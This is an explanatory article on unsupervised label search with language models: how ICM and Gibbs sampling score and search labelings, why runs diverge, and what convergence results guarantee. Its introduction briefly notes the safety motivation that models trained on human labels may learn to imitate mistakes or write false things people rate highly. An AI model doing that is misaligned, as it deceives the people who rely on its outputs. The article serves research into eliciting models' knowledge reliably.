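# Label search scored by a language model: why runs end in different labelings, and whether the result can be trusted

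## What does it mean to search for the labels a model finds most coherent?

Label search labels a dataset without human labels. It starts with a list of unlabeled examples, such as claims that are either true or false, and a pretrained language model, meaning one trained to predict text but not trained further on human instructions or ratings. A program tries out *labelings*, each of which assigns a label to every example. It uses the model's probabilities to compute a *score* for how well the labels fit together, and keeps changing labels to raise the score. The search uses no information about which labels are correct. The method assumes that the model learned the relevant concept from its training text, and that correct labels will therefore fit together better than incorrect ones.

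The program has to search because the number of possible labelings quickly becomes too large to score them all. With two possible labels and N examples, there are 2^N labelings. Ten examples have 1,024, few enough to score one by one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a label search, internal coherence maximization (ICM), and tested it on datasets that included 2,560 claims from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Those claims have 2^2560 possible labelings, a number with 771 digits.

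The usual alternative is to pay people for labels, which works as long as people can judge the task. Where they can't, training on their labels can teach a model to imitate human mistakes, or to write false things that people rate highly. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that this may get worse as models take on more complex work. As a test case, Wen and colleagues used a task on which the model is already much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it had to pick the man's. Human accuracy was about 60%. The model reached about 80%, both with ICM's labels and with *golden labels*, the benchmark's own reference answers. Human labels would therefore have been worse training data for that task. But the researchers needed golden labels to measure the 80%,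 and there are none in the situations that motivate the method.

The main part of the ICM score is *mutual predictability*. Hide the label of one example, show the model every other example with its label, and read off the log probability that the model gives to the hidden label. Do this for each example in turn and add up the results:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labeled examples})$$

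Here $x_i$ is an example and $y_i$ its label. A log probability is never above zero, so a sum close to zero means that the model could predict nearly every label from the others. ICM then subtracts a penalty for pairs of labels that contradict each other. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use a similar sum, which they call *coherence*. They label the examples one at a time and condition each label only on the earlier ones.

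### Four claims about lying and code

An appendix to the ICM paper has an example small enough to work through by hand. It uses four claims in two mirrored pairs. One pair compares lying with honesty, and the other compares hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks that a program is supposed to pass) with writing correct code. Each claim is labeled True or False, so there are 16 possible labelings.

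Most of these labelings make no sense, because if lying is more harmless than honesty, then honesty is not more harmless than lying. In the body of the paper, Wen and colleagues state a weak version of this *logical consistency* rule, in which two mirrored claims cannot both be True. Taken literally, that leaves nine labelings, including the one that labels every claim False. In the appendix they use a stricter version, in which mirrored claims must get different labels, which leaves four.

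| Labeling | Lying is more harmless than honesty | Honesty is more harmless than lying | Hacking tests is more harmless than correct code | Correct code is more harmless than hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | False | True | False | True |
| Inverted | True | False | True | False |
| Honesty and hacking | False | True | True | False |
| Lying and correct code | True | False | False | True |

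The upright labeling is coherent. If the label on the last claim is hidden, the labels on the lying pair still suggest that True goes with the more harmless option, so a model with some grasp of harmlessness should label the last claim True. The inverted labeling is coherent for the same reason, with True and False swapped throughout. The two mixed labelings have no single idea behind them, because the lying pair and the code pair follow opposite rules. When the program hides one label in a mixed labeling, a model can often still work it out from the mirrored claim, which stays in view, but it loses the support of the other pair.

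Models differ in whether they can follow an inverted labeling. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that when every label in a prompt is flipped, large models' accuracy drops below random guessing, which means they are following the flipped pattern, while smaller models' accuracy doesn't drop that low. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model eight film reviews with flipped sentiment labels. On new reviews, it matched the flipped labels only about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that even when models do learn flipped labels from a prompt, they learn them more slowly than ordinary or arbitrary ones.

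So the ordinary meanings of "True" and "False" affect the model's predictions, and they should favor the labeling that uses the words normally over the one that swaps them. Wen and colleagues make the same point about their example, in which the model gives a higher probability to labeling both sensible claims True than to labeling both False. The margin may well be smaller for a large model, since large models are better at following a flipped pattern, but that is a guess from prompting experiments, none of which ran a label search.

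Contrast-consistent search, an older method, has nothing to break the tie. It searches the model's activations for a direction along which a claim and its negation get confident, opposite values, but it cannot determine which end of that direction means "true". When Wen and colleagues compared it with ICM, they therefore checked both ends against the golden labels and reported the better result.

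### How a search gets stuck

Local search starts from one candidate and repeatedly moves to a neighboring candidate with a higher score. For strings of two-valued labels, neighbors usually differ in a single position. Here a single flip would break the consistency rule, so the smallest permitted change swaps both labels of one pair. One swap can turn the upright or the inverted labeling into either of the mixed ones. The four labelings therefore form a square, with upright and inverted at opposite corners.

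Suppose, as the example suggests, that both mixed labelings score lower than both tidy ones, and that a run starts at "honesty and hacking". If the program checks the code pair first, swapping those labels raises the score and produces the upright labeling. If it checks the lying pair first, swapping those labels also raises the score but produces the inverted labeling. In either case the run then stops, because every permitted swap would lower the score. Two runs can therefore start from the same labels and end with opposite labels on every claim.

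The *visiting order* is the order in which the program takes up the examples. A *local optimum* is a labeling that no single permitted change improves, whether or not a better one exists elsewhere. Upright and inverted are both local optima. A *basin* is the set of starting points from which the search usually ends at the same local optimum. The *seed* is the number that fixes every random choice in a run, including the starting labels and the visiting order, so anyone with the same seed and software can in principle replay the run.

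The size of a basin depends on the search as well as the scores. *Local Optima Networks* (2014) distinguishes a search that checks all neighbors and takes the best from one that picks a neighbor at random and takes it if it is any improvement. In the four-claim example with a random start, checking all neighbors sends both mixed labelings to the upright one, so only the one in four runs that start at the inverted labeling end there. With the same data and model, picking neighbors at random sends each mixed labeling to the upright or inverted one with equal chance, so half of all runs end up inverted.

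Checking every neighbor before each step takes a lot of compute. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that calculating mutual predictability once takes one pass through the model for every labeled example. With 2,560 labeled claims and as many possible single flips, a single step would take about six and a half million passes. Practical methods instead consider examples in random order. ICM also accepts some changes that lower the score, which gives it a chance to escape a local optimum.

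Labeling each example on its own, without a search, does not help either. Qiu and colleagues give a toy case with two questions: which sauce goes on a burger and which goes with fries. They set the probability of mayonnaise on both at 0.3 and of mayonnaise on just one close to zero. The remaining 0.7 is split evenly among four combinations without mayonnaise, including mustard on the burger with ketchup on the fries, so each has a probability of 0.175. Mustard is then a likelier burger sauce than mayonnaise (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup is likelier than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. Someone who picks the likeliest answer to each question separately can therefore choose mustard and ketchup, a combination little more than half as probable as mayonnaise on both. A search that changes one answer at a time stays there, because to reach mayonnaise on both it must first put mayonnaise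 on just one, which has a probability close to zero.

*Path dependence* means that runs with the same data, model, score and settings end in different labelings because of their start or their visiting order, as the two runs on the square did. (The term is also used in work on neural network training, where the order of the training data can affect the result.) It doesn't apply if someone rewords the prompt between runs, because that changes the model's probabilities and therefore the score. Any amount of disagreement counts, whether two runs on 2,560 claims differ on a dozen borderline cases or on every claim, so a report of path dependence isn't very useful unless it includes how much the labelings differ.

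### Three ways to end up with bad labels

A run can produce bad labels because of a *wrong target*, meaning that the best-scoring labeling doesn't match the concept people wanted. To create such a case, Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no way to infer the preference for sun poems. Canavan and colleagues found a less artificial case with political statements. They asked for factual correctness, but most of the methods they tried, which were less compute-intensive relatives of ICM, produced labels that tracked political leaning more closely than correctness. They attribute this to *salience*, how readily a model picks up a feature as the thing that the labels are about.

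Another possibility is a *failed search*, in which the wanted labeling has the best score but the program never reaches it. The run that ended on the inverted labeling is an example. In preliminary trials of ICM, the search often got stuck in a poor starting position when every example began with a random label.

In a *near-tie*, several different labelings score almost equally. If we replace "harmless" in the four claims with an invented word, so that lying is more "blicket" than honesty, the upright and inverted labelings have nearly the same score. Even a perfect search would then choose between them on a tiny difference. The score doesn't determine an answer here, so it would be odd to call the result a failure of the search, nor does it mean the model is using a wrong concept.

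A wrong target and a failed search are different problems, and more computing time can fix only the second. Machine translation researchers call it a search error when the software misses the highest-scoring translation, and a model error when the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used a slow but exact search to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. The usual approximate search had missed the highest-scoring translation for 57.7% of them. But for 51.8% of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation was empty, with no words at all. The search errors had been hiding this model error. With the exact search, the quality measure (BLEU, which compares a translation with a human reference) fell from 30.3 to 2.1.

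A *degenerate labeling*, which gives every example the same label, is highly predictable but useless. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule on one of their datasets, the search almost always ended in one, and a stronger search would only have reached it sooner. On a very small dataset, brute force can show whether a bad result comes from the search or from the score. Twenty examples with two possible labels have about a million labelings, and scoring them all shows which is best and how close the runners-up are. Datasets of realistic size have too many labelings to score them all.

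A repeatable labeling may still be wrong. Checking repeatability requires no golden labels, only more runs with different seeds and a count of how often they agree. Repeatability is a practical concern, since Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM's published results with the official code. Near-ties and failed searches will often make runs disagree, but if a poor local optimum has a large enough basin, every run can end there and the result will look stable. A wrong target may cause no disagreement at all. If the most salient pattern in the data is a mistaken belief that many people share, every seed may lead to it. Canavan and colleagues warn that without reference labels, such a failure can go unnoticed until the method fails catastrophically.

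## How does internal coherence maximization search, step by step?

ICM starts from a few randomly labeled examples and labels the rest one at a time. At each step, the program picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the labels so far, repairs contradictions, and decides whether to keep the result. It can return to an example later and change its label. The seed affects almost every part of this procedure. Since each label depends on the ones before it, a small early difference can affect the rest of the run.

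### The score

Wen and colleagues combine mutual predictability and logical consistency into one number:

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples labeled so far, $\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)$ is its mutual predictability, and $\mathcal{I}(D)$ is the number of contradictions in it. The weight $\alpha$ is always set to 50 at first and sometimes lowered to 30 or 20.

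With $\alpha$ at 50, a contradiction lowers the score only slightly. The formula for $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts each pair of examples in both directions, so one contradiction takes 2 points off the score. A fall of 0.04 in the summed log probability has the same effect, and that is about what happens if the model's probability for a single label drops from 0.90 to 0.86. A search guided only by the score would therefore keep a contradiction if removing it made the labels slightly less predictable. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score left many contradictions in place, so they added a separate repair step.

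For comparisons, ICM's consistency rule is the weak rule for mirrored claims. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with proposed solutions, the rule is that two different answers to a problem cannot both be True. Wen and colleagues state the same rule for TruthfulQA, but Shrivastava and colleagues report that the rule ICM actually uses there relies on the golden labels. That rule requires answers to the same question to get the same label if their golden labels match, and different labels if they don't.

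One TruthfulQA question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same golden label, so the rule allows only all True or all False. If the model labels London correctly with high confidence, the rule can supply the correct labels for the other three, even if the model has no information about them. The rule therefore gave the search some information about which labels were correct, which makes the results on TruthfulQA weaker evidence for labeling without supervision than the results on the other datasets.

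The score also depends on small details of the prompt. The prompts in ICM's public code ended with a space. Llama models usually treat a space as the beginning of the next word, so ending the prompt with one makes a number more likely to follow. In an example from Shrivastava and colleagues, a model continues "The capital of France is" with Paris, but with a distance from Spain if a space is added at the end. When they removed the space from the labeling prompts, accuracy improved a little if the prompt had no examples and more if it had randomly labeled examples. Even one extra space therefore counts as rewording the prompt, so comparing runs with and without it can't show path dependence.

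### One run from start to finish

The program first picks K examples at random and gives them random labels. Wen and colleagues found that K = 8 often works well. If the labels are fair coin flips, all eight will be wrong in one run in 256, and at least six will be right in about one run in seven. Even random labels help, because they show the model what the task looks like. Shrivastava and colleagues found that four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy over a prompt with no examples by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA.

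With K = 0, accuracy was close to chance. A large K adds noise that the search has to undo. The search often got stuck when every example started with a label, whether the labels were random or the model's own unaided predictions.

After repairing any contradictions among the eight, the program repeats four steps:

1. It picks an example at random, which may or may not already have a label. Unlabeled examples that share a consistency rule with a labeled one get extra weight, for instance 100 times the usual.
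2. It shows the model all the other labeled examples and takes the label that the model rates most probable for this one.
3. If the new label contradicts another, it tries the permitted combinations of labels for the two examples and picks the one with the best score.
4. It compares the score with the score before the step. If the score rose, the program keeps the change. If not, it keeps the change with probability $\exp(\Delta/T)$, where $\Delta$ is the change in score (zero or negative here) and $T$ is the *temperature*, which falls as the run goes on.

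The extra weight in step 1 strongly affects the order in which the program labels examples. In a dataset of 1,024 mirrored pairs of comparisons, with eight starting examples from eight different pairs, equal weights would give the program an 8 in 2,048 chance, or 0.4%, of picking one of their partners next. If the partners have weight 100 and everything else has weight 1, the chance is 28%. The program therefore tends to complete a pair soon after it labels one half. This means the starting examples influence which examples come next as well as what labels they get.

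The program repairs contradictions in step 3 before making its decision in step 4 because an old mistake might otherwise lead it to reject a correct new label. Suppose the set already wrongly labels "lying is more harmless than honesty" as True. The program now picks the mirrored claim, and the model correctly rates True as most probable, which contradicts the old label. The program tries each of the two ways to label one claim True and the other False, and (under the weaker rule) also tries labeling both False, scoring the whole set each time. If the correct combination wins, the same step also corrects the old mistake.

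The program accepts a repair only if the repaired version scores higher than the contradictory one. Because a contradiction lowers the score only a little, some can survive, at least for a while. The program also stops after a maximum number of repairs, but Wen and colleagues don't give that number.

In tests that labeled 128 examples from each of three datasets, runs took an average of 2.0 steps per label on Alpaca (pairs of chatbot responses, compared for helpfulness and harmlessness), 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K. These averages include steps in which the program rejected a label or went back to an old one. The pseudocode uses N for both the number of steps and the number of examples, which would mean one step per example, so the actual runs must have continued past N steps.

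Steps get slower as the set grows, and Shrivastava and colleagues calculate that the total number of passes through the model grows with the square of the number of examples. Their run on 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took hours on four H200 chips. A simpler method, which feeds the model's predictions back as examples for a second round, labeled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to a random sample of 2,024 moral judgments from a collection of about 1.7 million, to limit the compute required. Running the search with ten seeds takes ten times as much compute as running it once.

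### How quickly the search becomes strict

Simulated annealing, the family of methods that inspired ICM, gets its name from the slow cooling of metal. A high temperature lets the program accept many changes that lower the score, and a low one lets it accept few. Wen and colleagues start at a temperature of 10, set a floor of 0.01 and use a "cooling rate" of 0.99. At step $n$ the temperature is

$$T = \max\left(0.01,\ \frac{10}{1 + 0.99 \ln n}\right)$$

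The table applies these settings to a change that lowers the summed log probability by 0.1, roughly the effect of the model's probability for one label falling from 0.90 to 0.81 while nothing else changes. All the figures are calculated from the published settings, not measured. The last row corresponds to the length of a single search over all 2,560 TruthfulQA claims at 2.5 steps per claim.

| Step | Temperature | Chance of accepting the change, α = 50 | Chance of accepting the change, α = 20 |
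|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 3.05 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.28 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 6,400 | 1.03 | 0.008 | 0.14 |

More than three quarters of the cooling happens in the first ten steps, when at most 18 examples have labels. Annealing normally starts with a complete solution and uses the hot phase to rearrange all of it, but in ICM the hot phase ends before most examples have labels. If the first dozen or so labels fit the wrong concept, the program adds the rest at temperatures where it rarely accepts a change that lowers the score.

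The temperature then hardly moves, and a run would need about $10^{438}$ steps to reach the floor of 0.01. That floor and the rate of 0.99 would make more sense in the other common schedule, which multiplies the temperature by the rate at every step, as described in *Decay Schedules*, part of the documentation for the Python search library mlrose. With the same three numbers, that schedule would stay hotter than ICM's for roughly the first 180 steps and reach the floor at step 688, after which the program would accept almost no losses. Reimplementing ICM with 0.99 as this kind of rate would therefore produce a different search.

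The weight $\alpha$ also acts as a temperature control because it multiplies every change in predictability. Lowering it from 50 to 20 has the same effect on those changes as multiplying the temperature by 2.5. Wen and colleagues say that a large $\alpha$ usually gives better labels but can make the program reject too many of them, so they sometimes lower it if the search is slow, without looking at any validation data. But lowering $\alpha$ also makes contradictions count more relative to predictability, so runs with different values of $\alpha$ maximize different scores.

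Other implementations of ICM use different settings. Asankhaya Sharma's Python package, described in ecosyste.ms' *Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)* (2025), starts with 20 random labels, an $\alpha$ of 100 and a temperature of 3. With these settings, the chance of accepting the change in the table at the first step would be under 4%, compared with 61% under the published settings. The package's default seed is always 42, so agreement between two runs with the default settings would be no evidence that the labeling is stable.

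Another version uses the published settings by default but, according to ecosyste.ms' *Implementation of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) algorithm* (2025), applies no consistency rule to TruthfulQA. Two people who report "ICM" results on that dataset may therefore have used different scores.

### Adding a label usually costs points

The score has an odd property when the set is still growing. Each new label adds a log probability, which is zero or negative. An empty set scores exactly zero, and no set of labels can beat that. If we leave contradictions aside, the change in score from adding a label $y$ to example $x$ is

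$$\Delta = \alpha \left[ \log P(y \mid x, D) + \sum_{i \in D} \big( \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{others and } y) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{others}) \big) \right]$$

The first term is the amount by which the new label itself lowers the score. The sum is the new label's effect on the labels already there, which may become easier or harder to predict. The score rises only if the existing labels become easier to predict by enough to outweigh the first term.

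That becomes less likely as the set grows. Qiu and colleagues argue that if a dataset has many examples that depend only weakly on each other, the context for predicting any one of them soon saturates, meaning further labels barely change the prediction. Adding a label then lowers the score, and the small improvement in other predictions makes up little of the loss.

Suppose a new label has no effect on the old ones. At step 100 with $\alpha = 50$, the program would accept a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.99 about 76% of the time. It would accept one with a probability of 0.9 5% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.6 less than one time in a million. The program would therefore label easy examples first, and hard ones only after it had enough labels to make the model confident. Shrivastava and colleagues suspected that ICM's rejection rule has this effect. They tried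 to reproduce the effect in a simpler method by reusing only the model's most confident predictions. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference with more rounds.

The reported speeds are hard to reconcile with such strict acceptance. The program starts with eight labels and takes 2.5 steps per example, so to label 128 examples it must accept at least 120 new labels in 320 steps, or more than one in three. This could happen if $\alpha$ was lower than 50, if the program averaged the log probabilities instead of adding them, or if new labels made the old ones noticeably easier to predict, which is plausible in a small set.

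Wen and colleagues' published formula is a sum, and Alizadeh and colleagues also describe it as one. An average would make sets of different sizes easier to compare, but it would greatly change the search. With 1,000 labels, a fall of 0.1 in the sum is a fall of 0.0001 in the average, so at step 1,000 the program would accept that change more than 99% of the time instead of 2%. A single contradiction would also count for much more, since its 2 points would outweigh a fall of 40 in the summed log probability. The published temperatures therefore have very different effects depending on whether a program computes the sum or the average, and anyone who reuses an implementation should check its code before interpreting a run.

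Final scores are comparable only between runs that labeled the same examples. If one run stops with 250 labels and another with 256, the first may score higher just because it left out the six hardest examples.

### Where chance and order come in

Qiu and colleagues restate ICM in a few lines of pseudocode, as finding the labels with the highest mutual predictability by some method of discrete optimization. Nothing in that definition depends on a seed. In an actual run, chance or order can affect the result at these points:

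- The program picks the starting examples at random. For 2,560 claims and K = 8, there are about $10^{25}$ ways to choose and label them.
- It gives those examples random labels.
- It picks the next example at random, with the extra weight for linked examples. The weights change whenever a label is added, so the order depends partly on which labels the program accepted earlier.
- If there are several contradictions, it picks one of them at random to repair first. That repair can change which contradictions are left.
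- It draws a random number to decide whether to accept a change that lowers the score.
- It has to put the labeled examples in some order in the prompt. The formula treats them as a set, but a language model reads a sequence, and its probabilities can depend on the order.

The visiting order would matter even if the program never accepted a loss. The ninth example's label depends on the first eight labels, the tenth's depends on the first nine, and so on. If the program visits a clear example before a borderline one, the clear example's label can determine the borderline one's. In the opposite order, the program labels the borderline example with less evidence, and that label then becomes evidence for every later one.

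Splitting the data into batches adds another source of variation. ICM needs all the labeled examples to fit in one prompt. Wen and colleagues could fit about 160 Alpaca examples into the model's context when they used them as prompts, but their Alpaca training set has 2,048. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code on a batch of 256. When a dataset is labeled in separate batches, each batch gets its own random start and hot phase, and the search doesn't ensure that two batches settle on the same concept. The result then also depends on which examples are in each batch, and repeating the run with the same batches won't reveal this.

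### Why ICM is not a sampler

ICM accepts some drops in score at random, but it always proposes the label that the model gives the highest probability. It therefore differs from a sampling method, in which every labeling turns up occasionally and better ones turn up more often. If the model gives True a probability of 0.51 and False 0.49, ICM proposes True every time it visits that example while the other labels stay the same. Gibbs sampling, which Qiu and colleagues use, would choose False in 49% of those visits.

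A proper sampler must also be able to undo its moves. If a standard annealing program that proposes random flips can go from labeling A to labeling B, it can also go back, and its acceptance rule balances the two directions so that each labeling appears with the right frequency. ICM can change False to True in the example above, but it can change the label back only if other labels change first or a repair does it. No temperature setting fixes this, because even at infinite temperature, where ICM would accept every proposal, it would still propose only the label the model rates most likely.

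When the program relabels an example, it tries only the label that the model rates most probable given all the other labels. The new label is therefore at least as probable as the old one, but the score can still fall because the change may make the other labels harder to predict. If the score falls, the random draw in step 4 decides only whether the program keeps the new label.

The four claims about lying and code show how this can leave a run stuck. In the "honesty and hacking" labeling, swapping both labels of the code pair would raise the score. But the program checks one claim at a time and shows the model the mirrored claim's label. If the model's prediction follows that label, the most probable label for each code claim is its current, wrong one. The program then proposes no change and has no contradiction to repair, so it never compares the current pair of labels with the swapped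 pair. In a larger dataset, enough correct labels on other pairs may outweigh the mirrored claim's label, and the repair step can then correct both labels at once.

ICM is best described as a greedy search, which takes the best-looking option at each step, with some random acceptance added. Annealing theorems guarantee the best solution if cooling is slow enough, but they assume that the proposals can eventually reach every labeling. ICM's slow cooling is therefore not enough on its own to guarantee that it finds the best labeling.

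### The version for large datasets

*Unsupervised Elicitation*, the blog post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, lists long inputs as one of the method's two important limitations. The comparisons they used to train a chat assistant could take thousands of tokens each, so only a few would fit in a prompt. For 5,000 of them, they used a variant that trains the model further on the labels (fine-tuning) instead of putting them in a prompt.

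The variant starts by labeling the whole dataset with the model's unaided predictions. In each round, the program splits the data at random into groups called folds, keeping examples that share a consistency rule together. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels of all the other folds and uses that copy to relabel the fold. With ten folds, this takes ten copies, instead of the 5,000 (one per example) needed to measure mutual predictability exactly. The program then merges the new labels, trains the main model on them and starts the next round. Wen and colleagues don't say how many folds or rounds they used.

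Repairs are simpler too. In each group of linked examples, the program finds the label the model is most confident about and changes the others to agree with it, without scoring the alternatives. If the model gives "A beats B" a 0.9 probability of being True and "B beats A" a 0.6 probability, the first stays True and the second becomes False.

This removes the randomness that came from the starting labels, the visiting order within a round and the acceptance step. The variant has no temperature and never calculates the score $U$ to decide whether a round improved the labels. The remaining randomness comes from the split into folds and from fine-tuning, which usually takes the training examples in random order. Two runs also start with the same labels, so they have less opportunity to diverge early on. But they share any mistakes the model makes without help, and their agreement is weaker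 evidence that a different start would have led to the same labels.

The variant's starting point is surprising, because Wen and colleagues found that the original search often got trapped when it began with the model's own predictions for every example. The variant may get trapped less often because it relabels every example in each round and can't reject the new labels. But the way it trains the main model could be a weakness. After the first round, the program has trained that model on every label, including those of the examples it will relabel next, and the copies for the next round start from this model. A copy is supposed to predict an example's label from the other examples, but it may instead repeat the old label that the main model learned.

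Relabeling everything at once can also cause a failure that relabeling one example at a time avoids. Suppose there are two folds, and the labels in the first follow the intended concept while those in the second are inverted. The copy trained on the first fold corrects the second, while the copy trained on the second inverts the first. After the merge, the first fold is inverted and the second is correct, so the dataset is as inconsistent as before. If the program had updated one fold before training on it, the two would have agreed. Using more folds makes an exact swap unlikely, as does the new random split in each round, which puts both kinds of labels into every fold. The copies then learn from a mixture, and whichever concept has a small majority in it, or is easier for the model to learn, can spread to the whole dataset.

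## How does Gibbs sampling over labels differ, and what is it guaranteed to find?

Gibbs sampling starts with a label on every example and redraws the labels one at a time. The algorithm of Qiu and colleagues repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example at random, giving every example the same chance.
2. Show the model all the other examples with their current labels, and read off the probability it gives to each possible label for this one.
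3. Raise each probability to the power β, rescale them to add up to one, and draw the new label at random from the result.

The program keeps whatever label it draws. Unlike ICM, it never calculates a score for the whole labeling, and it has no acceptance or repair step. The number β is the *inverse temperature*. If the model gives True a probability of 0.6 and False 0.4, the program draws True 60% of the time at β = 1, 84% at β = 4 and 98% at β = 10. With a very large β, it almost always draws the most probable label.

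### Earlier labels or all the others

Coherence adds up the log probability of each label given only the labels before it:

$$\chi(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{labeled examples } 1 \text{ to } i-1)$$

A language model processes text from left to right and gives a probability at every position, so one pass over a list of all the examples yields every term of this sum. Mutual predictability, which conditions each label on all the others, needs a separate prompt for each example. Qiu and colleagues say this requirement restricts ICM to tasks with few possible answers, such as multiple choice, while Gibbs sampling can also handle free text.

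Coherence is the log probability of the whole labeling, while mutual predictability measures how strongly the parts imply each other, however improbable the whole is. In the burger and fries example, if we set the near-zero combinations to exactly zero and lower the probability of mayonnaise on both dishes from 0.3 to 0.05, the four combinations without mayonnaise share the rest, 0.2375 each. Coherence is now higher for mustard and ketchup (−2.07) than for mayonnaise on both (−4.32). Mutual predictability is higher for mayonnaise on both, which gets the maximum score of zero because mayonnaise on one dish makes it certain on the other. Mustard and ketchup get −2, since each leaves two equally likely sauces for the other dish.

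A degenerate labeling that marks every example True can have high mutual predictability for the same reason. The surprise of the first few labels lowers its coherence, but that is a small part of the total in a dataset of thousands, so the labeling can score high on coherence too.

Qiu and colleagues expect the two sums to favor nearly the same labeling in large datasets, where one more example hardly changes a prediction. But the probabilities of two complete labelings may differ mainly because of their first few labels. In a larger version of the four claims about lying and code, a model might favor the usual meanings of True and False for the first five examples, then predict an upright or an inverted pattern equally well. If it gives each of the first five labels a probability of 0.9 in the upright labeling and 0.1 in the inverted one, the upright labeling is 9^5, or 59,049, times as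 probable. Mutual predictability would be about the same for both, because the model predicts each label given thousands of others.

### What the theorem guarantees

The convergence theorem of Qiu and colleagues describes how often a very long run visits each labeling. The target is a distribution in which more coherent labelings are more probable:

$$X^\beta(y) = \frac{2^{\beta \chi(y)}}{\sum_{y'} 2^{\beta \chi(y')}}$$

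At β = 1 this is the model's own joint probability. At β = 4, a labeling that the model finds twice as probable as another gets 16 times the weight. Let $y^{(0)}, \dots, y^{(n)}$ be the labelings in a run of $n$ updates, and pick one of them, $y^{(r)}$, at random. Then

$$y^{(r)} \xrightarrow{d} X^\beta \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

If a Gibbs sampling run is long enough, a labeling picked at random from its history follows the target distribution almost exactly, whatever labels the run started with.

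The theorem assumes that β stays constant. It also assumes *ergodicity*, meaning the program can get from any labeling to any other through single-label changes that each have nonzero probability. Finally, the model's probabilities must obey the *chain rule*, so that labeling example A and then B gives the same joint probability as labeling B and then A. Otherwise coherence depends on the order in which we list the examples, and the target isn't well defined.

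The proof shows why the program can redraw a label using all the others and still sample from a distribution defined by coherence, which scores each label using only the earlier ones. If two labelings differ in a single label, that example can be put last, because the order doesn't matter. The earlier terms of coherence are then the same for both labelings, and the remaining term is the log probability of the last label given all the others, which is what the program uses for the redraw. So under the target distribution, the program moves from one labeling to the other exactly as often as it moves back, which leaves the distribution unchanged. This is the standard argument for Gibbs sampling, and Qiu and colleagues don't claim it is new.

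The argument requires the program to change one label at a time. Qiu and colleagues also apply it to debate, in which copies of a model argue opposite sides. Simultaneous updates affect the proof, although Qiu and colleagues write that they make no difference. In the paper's pseudocode, each side replies to the other's previous argument, so the two new arguments don't depend on each other. If we redraw both sauces at once in this way, each sauce keeps its overall frequency but the link between the dishes disappears. At β = 1, mayonnaise on both dishes then occurs about 9% of the time instead of 30%.

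The same paper has a faster variant for large datasets, which keeps a random part of the labels fixed and redraws the rest at once. This variant is approximate, and the approximation is best when only a small part is redrawn. The theorem therefore applies only loosely to the paper's 100-seed experiment, which redrew 15 to 75 of 100 labels in each round.

Even where the theorem holds exactly, two runs can end in different labelings, because each run's final labeling is a random draw. In the sauces example at β = 1, two runs whose results no longer depended on their starting labelings would end in the same combination only about 21% of the time. Disagreement between Gibbs runs therefore doesn't by itself show path dependence. A higher β makes agreement more likely. As β goes to infinity, the target distribution puts all its probability on the most coherent labeling, or splits it evenly between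 several if they tie.

The theorem also doesn't establish how long a run must be. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark and add that *mixing*, the process by which a run becomes independent of its starting point, can become very slow as β rises. They call the method tractable because each update takes little compute and their own runs reached coherent labelings in a feasible number of rounds.

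### How long the sauces take

The sauces example is small enough to calculate the waiting times. For this calculation, each of the four combinations with mayonnaise on just one dish has a probability of 0.001. Mayonnaise on both dishes stays at 0.3, and the four combinations without mayonnaise have 0.174 each.

Suppose both dishes start with mayonnaise and β = 1. Whichever dish the program picks, the other one has mayonnaise, so the three possible results have probabilities in the ratio 0.3 to 0.001 to 0.001. The program therefore draws something other than mayonnaise with probability 0.002/0.302, or about 1 in 151. When it does, only one dish still has mayonnaise. If the program next picks the dish without mayonnaise, it almost certainly puts the mayonnaise back, and if it picks the other dish, it almost certainly replaces the mayonnaise there. About half of these departures therefore end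 in the group without mayonnaise, so the run crosses over about once in 300 updates.

At β = 4, the program raises these probabilities to the fourth power. Mayonnaise on both dishes gets a weight of 0.3^4 = 0.0081, and each combination with mayonnaise on only one dish gets 0.001^4 = 10^-12. The chance of drawing something else is 2 × 10^-12 / 0.0081, or about 1 in 4 billion. Half of the departures still fail, so the run crosses over about once in 8 billion updates. For any β in this range, the wait is about 300^β updates, because mayonnaise on both is 300 times as probable as each combination the run has to pass through.

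The long-run share depends only on the weights. Each of the four combinations without mayonnaise has a weight of 0.174^4, about 0.000917, so mayonnaise on both has a share of 0.0081 / (0.0081 + 4 × 0.000917), or 69%.

| β | Long-run share of mayonnaise on both | Average updates to cross from it to the other group | Average updates to cross back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 300 | 700 |
| 2 | 43% | 90,000 | 120,000 |
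| 3 | 56% | 27 million | 21 million |
| 4 | 69% | 8 billion | 3.7 billion |

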